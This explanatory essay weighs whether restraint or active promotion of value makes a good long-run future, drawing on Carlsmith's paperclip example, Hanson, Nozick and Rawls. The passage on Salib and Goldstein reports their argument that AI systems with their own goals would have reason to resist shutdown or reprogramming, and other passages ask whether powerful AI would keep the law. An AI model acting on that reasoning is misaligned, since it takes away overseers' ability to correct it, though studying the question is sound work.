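# Is restraint enough for the ethics of the long-run future, or must value be actively promoted?

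## Restraint, promotion and what "enough" could mean

The ethics of the long-run future is about what would make the coming centuries and millennia go well, and what people owe one another in shaping them. The agents who share that future will want different things, and one dispute is over whether it is enough for them to practise restraint. Restraint means that they do not kill, coerce, rob or deceive one another, and that they leave one another free to use what is theirs. The opposing view is that a good future also needs promotion, which means that agents act to bring about more of something valuable, such as joy, love, knowledge or beauty.

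The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay of January 2024, describes a case in which restraint holds perfectly and the future still looks badly spent. Imagine a liberal society much like our own with one extra cultural group, the people who like paperclips. The group dates from the 1960s. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulous about the law, and what they mainly want to do with their own money is make paperclips. Boxes of them fill the garages and back gardens, and the richer members own warehouses. (Carlsmith borrows the object from writing on AI risk, where the "paperclip maximizer", or Clippy, is a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips, people included.)

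The paperclip-lovers are also cleverer, more productive and better coordinated than nearly everyone else. Every deal they make is voluntary, fully informed and good for both sides, and people in general are richer and healthier than they would have been without the group. But the group's population, share of capital and political influence all grow, by open means, until analysts expect it to hold more power within a few decades than all other groups combined. Carlsmith then stipulates that success does not corrupt its members. They continue to respect everyone's rights, and they hide no suffering or slavery in the piles of paperclips. People with other tastes keep secure holdings that are very large by today's standards, but most of the future's resources still become paperclips.

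If nearly all reachable resources became literal paperclips, it would be hard to say who had a complaint. Carlsmith nonetheless thinks this would be a "catastrophic waste of potential", and he cites Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that roughly twenty billion galaxies are reachable. He is just as firm in distinguishing waste from conquest. He compares killing everyone and taking their property to invading a country, but thinks outcompeting them for the galaxies is more like winning a race to settle uninhabited land. He doubts that the galaxies were ever "ours" to lose. He presents this as his own view and concedes that other ethical views will rate the outcome differently.

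Some of the bleakness may come from the choice of paperclips as the example. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Slimepriestess complained that paperclips are a sort of anti-art, whereas real strangers' tastes usually produce something an outsider can partly enjoy. Someone who dislikes death metal can still admire the playing, and a universe filled with someone else's music would be a much smaller loss than one filled with paperclips. This is a fair point about how likely such waste is, but the argument depends only on it being possible.

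### Attack and steering

People who fear agents with different values tend to fear both attack and steering. They fear that the others will kill them, violate their basic rights, take their property or overthrow the government. They also fear that the others will gain power and, acting on their own values, steer civilization toward a future worth close to nothing. Talk of "wrong values" conflates these fears, and Carlsmith built the paperclip case to remove the fear of attack while keeping the fear of steering.

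The separation matters because the two worries justify different responses. If five people break into your house to kill you, you may kill all five when nothing less will save you. If you are dying and can reach the hospital only by driving over five people, you may not do it. The same number of lives is at stake in both cases, but only the intruders are aggressors. The paperclip-lovers are not aggressors, so the special permissions of self-defence don't apply. Their rivals may outbid them, outvote them or try to persuade them. If the rivals use violence, they become the aggressors, even if they meant to do good things with the galaxies.

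The worry about steering also doesn't require confidence in one's own values. Commenting on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai argued for keeping options open. Our descendants might settle which moral theory is correct only after immensely long study, and by then control only a small fraction of the universe because the rest has gone to AI systems with different goals. He argued that it would have been safer to keep the resources and hand them over later if that proved right. Carlsmith replied that a small group of programmers who controlled humanity's future could use the same argument against sharing power with everyone else. Wei Dai answered that such a group would provoke conflict and would have poor grounds for trusting its own moral judgement. His answer has some force, but it relies on facts about trust and error that might count against any group that holds on to power while it makes up its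 mind, including humanity.

Liberals have an explanation for why the steering worry should carry less weight. Carlsmith pictures the world as divided into spheres, such as a body, a house or a bank account, each properly under the control of some person or group. A meddling preference is about what others do within their own sphere. Disapproving of a neighbour's noise music or stamp collection is meddling, and being upset that a rich neighbour buys wire for paperclips seems to be meddling too. Objecting to torture in the neighbour's cellar is different, because the victim also has a sphere.

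Almost any view about what makes the world good will generate meddling preferences. An axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others, ranks whole worlds, including people's back gardens. If beauty makes a world better, then a world with a garden full of paperclip boxes is a little worse than the same world with a garden full of roses. An axiology could rank worlds only by how well people kept to their own spheres, but Carlsmith notes that such theories are rare. A person can still believe both that the boxes make the world worse and that she has no business removing them. Carlsmith takes this view of a civilization of peaceful paperclip-makers in which nobody suffers. He thinks a visitor with the power to take over their government and convert the factories to a better use should mostly leave the paperclip-makers alone.

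### Honouring a value and promoting it

The visitor is held back by a constraint, a limit on what an agent may do even when crossing it would bring about a better outcome. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, count constraints among the elements of common-sense morality, along with permissions and special obligations, such as those to one's family. One might instead try to capture rights by counting their violation among the bad things in the world and aiming to minimize it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* discusses this position under Robert Nozick's name for it, a "utilitarianism of rights", and classes it as consequentialist because it still makes an act right only insofar as the act maximizes the good. Someone who held it would rob one person to prevent two robberies, which a constraint against robbery forbids.

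Philip Pettit puts the contrast in general form in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (Pettit 2000), which considers how a person should respond to a value she recognizes. She can honour it by showing it in her own conduct and relationships (the 2000 paper uses the word "instantiate"), or she can promote it by acting so that there is as much of it as possible overall, whether in her own conduct or elsewhere. Suppose a father thinks that parents should look after their children. He might do most for children generally by touring the country to urge other parents on, though he would then see little of his own children. He would stay at home to honour the value but go on the tour to promote it. Consequentialism, as Pettit uses the word, is the view that the right response to value is always to promote it.

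The two responses often recommend the same act. In Pettit's example of pacifism, the Quakers, who would not themselves do violence, and Bertrand Russell, who wanted less violence in the world, both opposed the First World War but disagreed about the Second. *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (Pettit 2024) makes the same distinction between a person who shows respect to those she deals with and one who tries to increase the respect that people show one another. Pettit adds that the first person can also be described as a promoter, but of her own showing of respect.

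The same value can often be either honoured or promoted, so the distinction does not sort values into kinds, with rights for honouring and joy for promoting. A government promotes restraint when it bans a lawful movement that would abolish everyone's freedoms once in power. A person can honour beauty and love by living by them in her own house, without considering how much of them the world contains. In the paperclip world, everyone who cares about beauty can honour it safely, with plenty of room, for as long as they like, but they cannot fill the galaxies with it. Pettit came to doubt that every value open to promotion is also open to honouring, and his paper mentions outcomes somewhat detached from anybody's conduct, such as the survival of uninhabited wildernesses. A distant galaxy full of happy lives seems to be another example, since people living on Earth cannot exhibit it in their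 behaviour and can only help to bring it about.

### Enough for what?

Whether restraint is enough depends on what it is meant to be enough for, and there are at least three possibilities. It might be enough for right conduct, so that people who practise it have treated others as they should. It might be enough to avoid an empty future, in which joy, love, beauty and other valuable things have almost disappeared. Or it might be enough for what William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call a near-best future, which has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future.

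The paperclip-lovers do well by the standard of right conduct, at least on an ordinary liberal understanding. They also avoid an empty future, though only because Carlsmith stipulates that everyone else keeps an ample share. Whether their future is near-best depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose, for illustration, that the paperclip-lovers control 95% of reachable resources, paperclips have no value, and value is proportional to the resources put to good use. Then the future contains at most 5% of the value it could have had. If value instead levels off once each person has plenty, the same world might pass the 90% mark even with most of its galaxies full of paperclips. Carlsmith's talk of catastrophic waste presupposes something closer to proportional growth.

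A person can consistently say that restraint is enough for right conduct but not for a near-best future. The first judgement is about how people have treated one another, and the second is about how much good the world contains. Someone who inherits a fine violin and keeps it in a cupboard for fifty years wrongs nobody, but there is less music than there might have been. Conversely, a conqueror who seized the galaxies and filled them with joy might create a near-best future, but would have acted monstrously to do so. Carlsmith objects that utilitarianism, the theory that only total happiness counts, in principle recommends such a conquest to anyone strong enough, because living human bodies are a very inefficient way to turn matter into pleasure.

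A thoroughgoing consequentialist cannot so easily separate right conduct from good outcomes. On the theory Pettit sets out, the best choice maximizes rationally expected value. He thinks it irrational to settle for a satisfactory amount when the maximum is as easy to get, unless settling is an indirect way of maximizing. By that measure, the paperclip-lovers chose badly every time they could as easily have made something better. But Pettit allows that the best option may not be obligatory if it is so burdensome that we would not be willing to blame people for declining it. Perhaps giving up paperclips is such a burden for people who want little else. A consequentialist who accepted that could agree that the paperclip-lovers broke no obligation, but would still say that they ought, in a weaker sense, to have done otherwise.

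### Thin and thick restraint

Restraint also comes in more and less demanding versions. Thin restraint requires only that nobody steals or breaks an agreement or a law, and that the laws have a proper democratic origin. Even this is less definite than it sounds. Carlsmith asks when exactly something becomes someone's, whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclip-lovers to benefit poor people who prefer staples. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, tailcalled, raised the case of children. Parents may not abuse a child, but they may decide what the child eats, send it to school and have it vaccinated. All of these override the child's wishes about its own body and time, so the idea of a boundary does not by itself determine what is permitted. In practice people appeal to harm, but they disagree about what counts as harm. Anyone who holds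 that restraint is enough therefore needs some account of what people have a claim to, and that account will not be neutral between everyone's values, as Carlsmith accepts about his own position.

The thicker version, which Carlsmith calls niceness, also requires an agent to treat others with respect and dignity, deal with them on fair terms, not oppress them, and help them on their own terms when it can easily do so. These requirements rest on the idea that another agent's preferences carry some weight in themselves. If someone does not want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them, though other reasons may outweigh it. Carlsmith stops short of preference utilitarianism, which would make satisfying everyone's preferences the whole of ethics, partly because it would have to count the preferences of sadists.

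Thick restraint goes beyond restraint in the strict sense because it also asks people to help others when they can do so easily. Such help still doesn't amount to promoting joy or beauty, because the person being helped decides what it is for. For example, a nice neighbour of the paperclip-lovers will help them with their boxes.

On the other hand, the requirement could change the paperclip world a good deal. A group that owns most of twenty billion galaxies would lose very little by giving one away, so thick norms would seem to require its members to give a fair number to neighbours who want them for something else. Thin norms would not require this. How much the gifts improve the future depends on whether people who care about joy and beauty are still there to ask for galaxies. Carlsmith thinks the most minimal norms would allow such people to sell up or die out by lawful steps, and if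 that has happened, nobody will want a galaxy for that purpose.

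## The case that law and rights are enough

In the paperclip world nobody steals, cheats or kills, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks that is most of what people should want from neighbours with strange tastes. He argues that people who keep a common law all benefit, because they can trade and live safely side by side whatever they want. The philosopher Robert Nozick reached a similar conclusion from rights. He held that individuals have claims against one another that nobody may override to make the world better, and that nobody may force people to do more than respect those claims. Either argument could fail while the other held. If strangers could profit by robbing us, Hanson would lose his main reason for confidence, but Nozick would still call the robbery wrong.

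### Choosing a country

Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they wanted in the future. Most wanted weak robots that had no values of their own and that people could easily kill. Most of the roughly two dozen specialists at a workshop would accept highly capable robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. In a short essay, Hanson argued that both groups had missed what matters most, and he compared the question with choices people already know how to make.

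Suppose you had to leave your country and settle in another. Besides being near people you know and like, you would want to live where others would pay for your skills, where the things you enjoy were cheap, and where you had little reason to fear for your life or livelihood. You would hardly choose a country because its people were short and sickly and you could feel superior to them, or because of their answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs.

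Similar reasoning applies to deciding which immigrants to admit. You want capable, law-abiding people because you can do business with them. Their values matter in a few limited ways. In a democracy they might vote down the laws that help you prosper, and if they were very unhappy they might revolt. They might crowd your favourite hiking trail, or they might share your taste in food, so that local shops stock more of what you like. Hanson thinks peace and productivity usually outweigh such tastes.

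A retired person lives on what she owns instead of selling her skills, so she does not need to care whether the locals want her labour, but she still needs them to leave her property alone.

Hanson compares the period before robots become vastly more capable than people to immigration, and the period after to retirement. In the later period humans would have little to sell, but in a rich enough universe their "retirement income" should still buy them a comfortable, though not central, place. He concludes that in the long run, having a law that everyone can accept, that keeps the peace and that permits trade matters more than agreeing on the right values.

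These comparisons hold human nature fixed. Every country you might move to contains people who love their children and enjoy food and music, so you can take those values for granted and compare countries by their courts and prices. Hanson's answer, as Carlsmith reports it, is that he expects people to design AI systems for roughly human jobs, and so expects the systems' values to be not very alien. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, since a system could fit into the economy without wanting anything like what humans want. The answer also changes Hanson's position, because if he needs AI systems' values to be tolerably familiar, he isn't relying on law alone.

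### Reasons to fear strangers

The philosopher David Chalmers had written that a powerful AI with the wrong values would be disastrous by the standard of our own, and that an AI that was merely neutral about something we value could be disastrous too. For example, he did not expect humans to survive in the long run alongside a system that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. Hanson replied in *Seek Peace, Not Values* by asking what people have to fear from others who want different things.

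He thinks part of the fear of robots is inherited. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, and killing an unexpected stranger was probably the safest choice. This history helps explain the fear but does little to justify it, because people have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work between parties who look, talk and act differently. The parties need to know what behaviour to expect from one another and be able to translate one another's languages, but beyond that they don't need to share values.

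A more reasonable fear is that richer people will outbid you. A century ago, someone with a strong inherited love of working with horses could foresee that cars would lower the wages for that work. For many purposes only absolute wealth matters, but relative wealth matters for goods that are scarce and widely wanted, such as houses with a sea view. Hanson points out that this problem is worse when newcomers share your tastes, since newcomers who prefer mountains won't bid for your sea view. Modest savings now could keep many descendants alive later if property rights stay secure, because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence.

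That leaves war and theft, which he accepts as real dangers. But he thinks people have reduced them mainly by finding better ways to make commitments and monitor important acts, and that these methods rely little on empathy or resemblance. He adds that the mere possibility of future theft would be a poor reason for genocide today.

After readers took Hanson to mean that robots were harmless, he clarified that people do have things to fear from robots and that robots' values make some difference, but that worrying about how far those values differ overall distracts from more useful work. He recommended that humans and any strange, powerful creatures live intermingled, so that alliances of interest include members of both groups. He also wanted the same institutions to be used within and between the groups, with as few formal distinctions as possible.

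Hanson's reply deals much more fully with the fear of attack than with the fear of steering. Being outbid for a sea view is a personal loss, but someone who regrets that most of the galaxies will become paperclips may have a sea view and a secure income and still object that the universe will contain so little good. Hanson allows in passing that people may have such meddling preferences, but he gives them little weight. His argument is about what would make our lives go well among strangers, and by that standard a comfortable retirement is a success.

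Even the comfortable retirement depends on what people own. Hanson notes that horses did far worse than the people who loved them, because most horses could not earn their keep once cars arrived. Unlike horses, which had only their labour, retired humans would have savings, but these may not be enough if richer bidders raise the price of necessities. Suppose a family has a fixed income of 1,000 a year and needs 100 to stay alive. If competition for land and energy raises its cost of living twelvefold, to 1,200, the family starves even though no one has violated its rights. A family that owned its land would do much better, since the land would also rise in value. Hanson's reassurance therefore works best for people who enter the later period owning things that everyone will want.

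### Trading partners and benefactors

Katja Grace, replying to Hanson, distinguished two senses of sharing values. In the first, two people both love croquet, and each wants to play. This does neither of them much good, and each might be as happy if the other preferred something else. In the second, one person wants the other to have whatever he enjoys. Grace thought that people who hoped to give AI systems human values had the second sense in mind, and that in principle this would be far better than trade. She compared what a person gains by trading with the world economy to what he would gain if the economy's main aim were to please him.

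Trade gives people only what they can pay for, so those with the least to sell have the most to gain from living among agents who care about them rather than strangers who merely obey the law. In Hanson's later period, this group includes all humans. A retired human living among law-abiding strangers gets what her savings will buy, while agents who wanted her good for its own sake would provide what was good for her even if she couldn't pay for it.

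But Grace agreed with Hanson that law would and should receive more attention. Her reason was that outsiders cannot easily check an agent's values. When an agent is much cleverer than you, you cannot predict the means it will choose, so you have trouble telling from its conduct what it wants. You can more easily tell whether it has kept a simple rule. People already control companies with rules, although they choose friends for their values. Inspectors already struggle to establish whether a firm gave its workers proper toilet breaks, and they could hardly establish whether its break policy was close to the best by some agreed set of values.

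Grace also objected to talk of the values "we" should give AI, because only the programmers choose and everyone else must trust their goodness and competence. She thought rules matter more if AI improves gradually and no single agent outweighs the rest of society for a long time. If one system took control of everything almost at once, she agreed that its values would be the thing to worry about. Her defence of law is about keeping powerful agents in check when nobody can see their values. She still thought a world of benefactors would be better, if one were possible.

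In a comment on Hanson's essay, Wei Dai asked why anyone should seek peace instead of values when it was possible to seek both. He argued that solving the problem of values would give us everything, while solving the problem of peace alone would give us only a small share, and he found it puzzling to work only for the second-best outcome. Another reader asked whether humans should then hope to become the domesticated animals of more powerful creatures. Hanson answered that this would be far better than extinction.

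Hanson's main reply was that the dispute was about emphasis, and that he went by what had worked. With powerful foreigners, he argued, law, trade and treaties have done far better than attempts to change them through education and propaganda. He saw almost no chance of a solution that would make AI systems share human values. A commenter objected that foreigners were the wrong comparison because they already have values and protect them, whereas people bring their own children, pets and farm animals into existence and instil values in them with fair success. The objection weakens Hanson's historical evidence, since people will also make the first AI systems.

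As in the paperclip world, the value of the second-best outcome depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose, for illustration, that peace without shared values has a 60% chance of success and would leave humans with 5% of the resources, while shared values would secure all of them. If value is proportional to resources, seeking shared values is the better bet once its chance of success passes 3%, so "almost no chance" would have to mean less than that for peace alone to be the better goal. If value levels off once people have plenty, 5% of the galaxies may be nearly as good as all of them, and Hanson is right to prefer the likelier goal.

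### Why would the strong keep the law?

A retired person relies on courts and police that are stronger than any burglar. But in the later period Hanson describes, the robots would be stronger than human courts and police. Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that legal and social incentives would keep protecting people if AI systems had most of the hard power.

Hanson answers that the strong will need law to settle disputes among themselves, and that humans can prosper if the same law covers both. An AI system that owns property and signs contracts has reason to oppose a precedent that lets the powerful take what the weak own, since it may one day be the weaker party. A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on similar grounds, arguing that clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but don't, because their interests vary and they don't see themselves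 as one side. The reader expected future conflicts to divide AI systems too. Someone else replied that if the systems did not care about humans, the result might look the same to humans even without a coalition.

The pessimists have some historical support. The slaveholding states of America upheld contracts and titles among free citizens while treating other people as property. A strong group can keep the peace among its members and deny outsiders the law's protection, provided it can easily tell who is an outsider. Following Hanson's advice to live intermingled and avoid formal distinctions would make outsiders harder to identify. Wei Dai doubted that the advice would work for AI systems. He thought they would want to live apart from humans, because the environment that suits them is probably very different from ours. He also thought they would invent institutions suited to their own minds,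 in which humans could hardly take part.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have since examined the same problem with game theory in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). In their account, AI systems are currently the legal property of the companies that make them. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has reason to switch off or reprogram the first. A capable system with goals of its own has reason to resist, because it can't achieve those goals if the company switches it off or changes them. They argue that this puts humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

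Invented payoffs make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose each side faces these:

| What happens | Your payoff without trade | Your payoff with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep the peace | 3 | 8 |
| You attack and the other side does not | 4 | 4 |
| The other side attacks and you do not | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides attack | 1 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better to attack whether it expects peace (4 rather than 3) or an attack (1 rather than 0), so both attack and end up with 1. With trade, each side gets 8 from peace as long as the other keeps it too, so neither has a reason to strike first. But in this simple version, a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so peace also requires each side to trust the other to keep it.

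Salib and Goldstein reject two legal remedies that might seem more natural than trade. The first is to impose duties on AI systems and punish any breach. This would deter very little, because the systems already expect humans to switch them off. The second is to give the systems basic negative rights, such as a right against arbitrary shutdown. Humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring these rights as the systems grew more capable. Negative rights are also roughly zero-sum, benefiting one side at the other's expense, so whether they would bring peace depends on how much each side initially had at stake.

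Contracts, by contrast, leave both parties better off. Humans might promise an AI system some computing power to use for its own purposes, in return for a cure for a cancer. Salib and Goldstein expect peace to come from billions of ordinary bargains, because each side would lose the future gains by fighting. They don't propose a single contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other, since nobody would remain to sue after a breach. To make such bargains possible, they propose that the law let advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue those who injure them, as it already lets corporations do. The proposal doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

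If they are right, a bare agreement to leave one another alone is less stable than it looks, and restraint needs support from something like Hanson's productive partnership. This is a problem for his later period, when humans have little to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer that people may keep an absolute advantage at some tasks, and may keep a comparative advantage even if they don't. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 pages of research or make 10 nursing visits, while a person can write 1 page or make 2 visits. The system is better at both, but it gives up 10 pages of research for each visit it makes, while the person gives up only half a page. If the system gives the person 4 pages of research for each visit, both gain.

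Comparative advantage shows that some trade can benefit both sides. It does not show that a person can live on the proceeds, and the example of the horses again suggests otherwise. It also does not show that peace is more beneficial than conquest. If the land and energy that humans own became worth more to AI systems than anything humans could sell them, the 4 in the table would rise above the 8, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Salib and Goldstein claim only that beneficial bargains may remain possible for much longer than many people expect. They say that private-law rights are no panacea and that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways, and they present these rights as the foundation for further legal duties.

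### Rights as side constraints

Nozick's case for restraint rests on rights and does not depend on anyone gaining by it. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) opens with the claim that individuals have rights, and that there are things no person or group may do to them. These rights are negative, meaning that they forbid killing, assault and enslavement but do not by themselves oblige anyone to help. People have these rights before any government or agreement exists. The rights also limit governments, because people may not use a state to do what they may not do to one another directly.

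Nozick calls such rights side constraints. They rule out a "utilitarianism of rights", on which you should violate one right to prevent several violations. Suppose a gunman is about to murder three people, and you can stop him only by killing a bystander. The constraint applies to your own actions, so it forbids you to kill the bystander even though the gunman will then murder three people.

Nozick defends this by pointing out that people lead separate lives. Someone may sensibly undergo a painful operation to gain years of health, because the person who suffers also benefits. The same reasoning does not justify accepting a loss for one member of a society in return for a larger gain for others, because no larger being bears the loss and enjoys the gain. The bystander dies, and only the other people benefit. John Rawls had made much the same criticism of utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice*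 (1971), where he wrote that each person has an "inviolability founded on justice" which even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* raises a doubt about each step of Nozick's argument. A utilitarian need not believe in a social being with a good of its own. She can say that it is rational to reduce suffering wherever it occurs, and that prudence about one's own life is a special case of this. Even if nobody can add up gains and losses across lives, it follows only that the larger gain doesn't justify killing the bystander. Nozick needs the further claim that killing the bystander wrongs him, which he bases on the idea that we must respect each person as someone with ends of his own. The entry describes this as suggestive but not compelling.

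Richard Arneson makes a related complaint in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), accusing Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may well give us some reason not to use one person for the sake of others, but a strict side constraint needs a reason that nothing outweighs. Nozick left open, in a footnote, whether constraints hold when breaking them is the only way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

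He also wavers about what a right protects. In one chapter he allows people to cross certain boundaries without consent if they fully compensate the victim. On that view a government might take a galaxy from the paperclip-lovers if it left them no worse off by their own standards, though it is hard to see what could compensate people who want little except paperclips. When he discusses property, he returns to a stricter view, on which an owner has the right to decide what happens to their property and compensation does not excuse interference.

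### No target for the distribution

Someone might accept Nozick's constraints and still object that the paperclip-lovers have too much. Nozick's reply is that there is no right overall distribution to aim at, and that a holding is just if its owner acquired it justly from nature, received it in a just transfer, or got it back after an injustice.

He criticises what he calls end-state principles, which judge a distribution by its figures alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the criticism with three people whose incomes might be 12, 10 and 9, or 4, 22 and 13, or 20, 8 and 8. Someone who wants the largest total will choose the second distribution, and an egalitarian will choose the first. But in the second, the person listed first is a slave, owned by the person with 22 and overseen by the person with 13. In the first distribution he is a slave for one week in each month,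 and in the third he is free. Anyone judging whether these distributions are just would want to know this, and the incomes alone don't reveal it.

Other principles distribute holdings according to some feature of people, such as effort or moral desert. Nozick calls these principles patterned and tests them with an example about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. The example starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks is just. A million fans each pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. The new distribution no longer fits the pattern, but everyone was entitled to the money they started with, and the fans gave him theirs freely. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust. If it isn't, taking the money back to restore the pattern deprives people of the holdings that the pattern was supposed to give them.

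Like Chamberlain, the paperclip-lovers grew rich through voluntary deals, though on a much larger scale. Anyone who says that most of the galaxies ought to go to joy or knowledge is proposing a target for the distribution, and a near-best future is also such a target. Nozick could agree that such a future would be better, but he would deny that this gives anyone a claim to the paperclip-lovers' property.

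Rawls answered the Chamberlain argument by pointing out that his principles apply to a society's basic institutions. People earn their money knowing that the state will tax some of it, so the tax does not take away anything they were entitled to expect. The reply on Nozick's behalf in the encyclopedia's entry is that tastes, needs and opportunities keep changing, so a government trying to hold to its aim would have to keep changing the rules in ways people could not foresee.

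The exchange matters for the galaxies because nobody owns them yet. Before anyone settled them, a society could reserve a share for uses other than paperclips without taking back anything it had already granted. The Chamberlain argument begins with people who already have full rights over their money, so it can't show what rights the first settlers should receive. Nozick says little about how anyone comes to own unowned things.

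### A framework for utopia

Nozick's minimal state only protects life, liberty, property and contract. It may not redistribute income or make people virtuous, and these limits would also seem to rule out a tax to support orchestras. Nozick admits in his preface that such a state may seem "pale and unexciting" and hardly worth fighting for. He replies to that worry in the last part of his book.

Nozick asks readers to consider how different people are. Essential Scholars (2023), an introduction to his thought, reproduces part of his list, which includes Elizabeth Taylor, Bertrand Russell, Frank Sinatra, Socrates, Buddha, Picasso and "you, and your parents". He finds it incredible that one kind of society would be best for all of them, and even more incredible that we already know enough to describe it. He imagines cavemen sitting down to design the best society for all time, and asks whether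 the reasons we smile at them also apply to us.

Nozick therefore prefers to let people's choices filter communities rather than to design an ideal one. People start whatever communities they like, recruit members, and leave when they are dissatisfied, all under the protection of a common framework. The communities that people want to live in survive and are imitated, and the others change or close. A community may demand far more of its members than the state does. Socialists, for example, may hold their goods in common, provided nobody has to join. In a later essay, Nozick took the Israeli kibbutzim as a fair test of how many people would join such a community, and about 6% of the country's adults had chosen to live in one. Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, calls the resulting minimal state an inspiring "meta-utopia".

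Nozick meant this argument to work without his claims about rights, since it starts from our ignorance of what suits people. He distinguishes utopians who want a utopia for themselves and willing companions, those who hope to persuade everyone to join, and "imperialistic" utopians who would force everyone in. The framework accommodates everyone except the imperialists. But if Nozick objects that their coercion is wrong, he is relying on rights again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he can avoid this by saying that people learn more about good communities when they are free to leave bad ones, so even a would-be imperialist has reason to doubt his own plan.

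The framework is a good answer to the charge that people who practise restraint must be indifferent to joy, love or beauty. Anyone may devote their life to these things, found a city of musicians and try to convert the neighbours, but no one may force others to take part. In his last book, published in 2001, Nozick still held that respect for negative rights was the only part of ethics a society may enforce, though he placed further layers of ethics above it.

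However, the filter selects for what members choose, and people who love paperclips will happily stay in a paperclip community. Nozick says that the framework is compatible with every utopian vision "while guaranteeing none". It will produce a good future if enough people want good things and can afford them, and it is unclear whether competition between communities under law makes that likely. The reply from ignorance is also weaker in an extreme case, because we may be unable to describe the best society and still be fairly sure that it is not a galaxy of paperclips.

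### A duty to the future that ends

Rawls asks more of each generation than Hanson or Nozick does. His just savings principle requires people to leave their successors the means to live under just institutions, so they may have to save and build as well as refrain from theft. Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle* describes two stages. During accumulation, each generation saves at a rate suited to its circumstances, so a poor society saves less than a rich one. Once the society has the material base that just institutions need, the maintenance stage begins, and justice requires each generation only to preserve that base and pass it on. Further saving is supererogatory, meaning good but not required, and Rawls treats saving for other purposes as a separate matter.

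*The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics* (2021) contrasts Rawls's aim with that of the utilitarian theory of optimal growth. Under the utilitarian theory, people should save another pound whenever it would do more good later than now, even if those who receive it will already live under secure and just institutions. If the future is long enough and the returns high enough, the present generation could owe nearly everything it has. Rawls replaces this open-ended demand with a definite goal and requires the generations to share fairly the burden of reaching it.

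In his later work, Rawls said that people should save at the rate set by the principle that any generation would have wanted earlier generations to follow. Marcos Picchio defends this explanation but draws a conclusion from it that Rawls did not want. Rawls usually has people choose principles by guarding against the worst outcome, but Picchio thinks that in this case they would look for the best possible one. He concludes that they would choose a principle requiring continual economic growth from one generation to the next. If he is right, the duty to save has no natural stopping point even by Rawls's own method, since people may always wish that their ancestors had left them more.

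The paperclip world easily satisfies Rawls's own version of this view. Its people have preserved a liberal society and handed it on, so they have done their duty to the future even if they leave most of the galaxies full of paperclips. The duty to maintain that society continues, though, and could be demanding over a very long future. Each generation would have to keep its courts honest and stop any group, even a popular and productive one, from overturning the equal liberties of the rest.

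### Living together without agreement

Nozick and Rawls argue from premises about persons that not everyone accepts. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, try to do without agreed foundations. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom would come to agree on a single ethics. They take their model from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared progress to sewing together a large quilt of many colours.

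Leibo and colleagues think the usual question about AI, how to align it with human values, presupposes a single coherent set of values that nobody has found. They would rather ask "How can we live together?" People with incompatible beliefs already manage it through courts, legislatures, property rules, traffic laws and habits of compromise. They may obey a law without sharing the values behind it, because they think it legitimate, the police will enforce it, it serves their interests, or they have always obeyed it. Leibo and colleagues recommend that different communities shape how the AI systems they use behave, and that authority over AI be spread across many overlapping centers, from users and developers to regulators.

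This gives Hanson's position some empirical support, since modern societies do keep the peace among people who disagree about God, fairness and the good life. Leibo and colleagues also cite research in which moral and political disagreements persist despite education and information. That research covers living people over years or decades, so it doesn't show what people would believe after the immensely long reflection Wei Dai had in mind. Persistent disagreement about what is valuable also doesn't show that all answers are equally good. Leibo and colleagues themselves describe stable coexistence as a precondition for flourishing, which is a weaker claim than saying that a good future needs nothing else.

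They also disagree with Nozick about how far one group may interfere with another. Nozick holds that rights come before institutions and limit what institutions may do. They regard rights and norms as tools that people developed by trial and error, and they expect communities to make demands of outsiders. Environmental groups lobby for rules that bind whole industries, and indigenous communities try to make developers negotiate under traditional systems of land tenure. On this account, the neighbours of the paperclip-lovers could campaign for a limit on wire through ordinary politics.

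The two views differ most over power. Leibo and colleagues want institutions strong enough to stop any one patch of the quilt from becoming so dominant that it threatens the whole. The paperclip-lovers are on course to hold more power than all other groups combined. Nozick would not object if they got there through voluntary deals, but Leibo and colleagues would have reason to support intervention well before then. Capping the group's power might leave more land and energy for people who care about joy and beauty, but only as a side effect. The cap is meant to preserve stability, and the same reasoning would apply if the growing group loved music.

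## Restraint plus a duty to prevent suffering

Carlsmith stipulated that the paperclip-lovers hide no suffering in their piles of paperclips. If police found a torture chamber in one of the warehouses, hardly anyone would call it the owner's own business. Some people conclude that agents who share the future should prevent serious suffering as well as exercising restraint, but that nobody has a duty to fill the world with joy, knowledge or beauty.

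### Behind closed blinds

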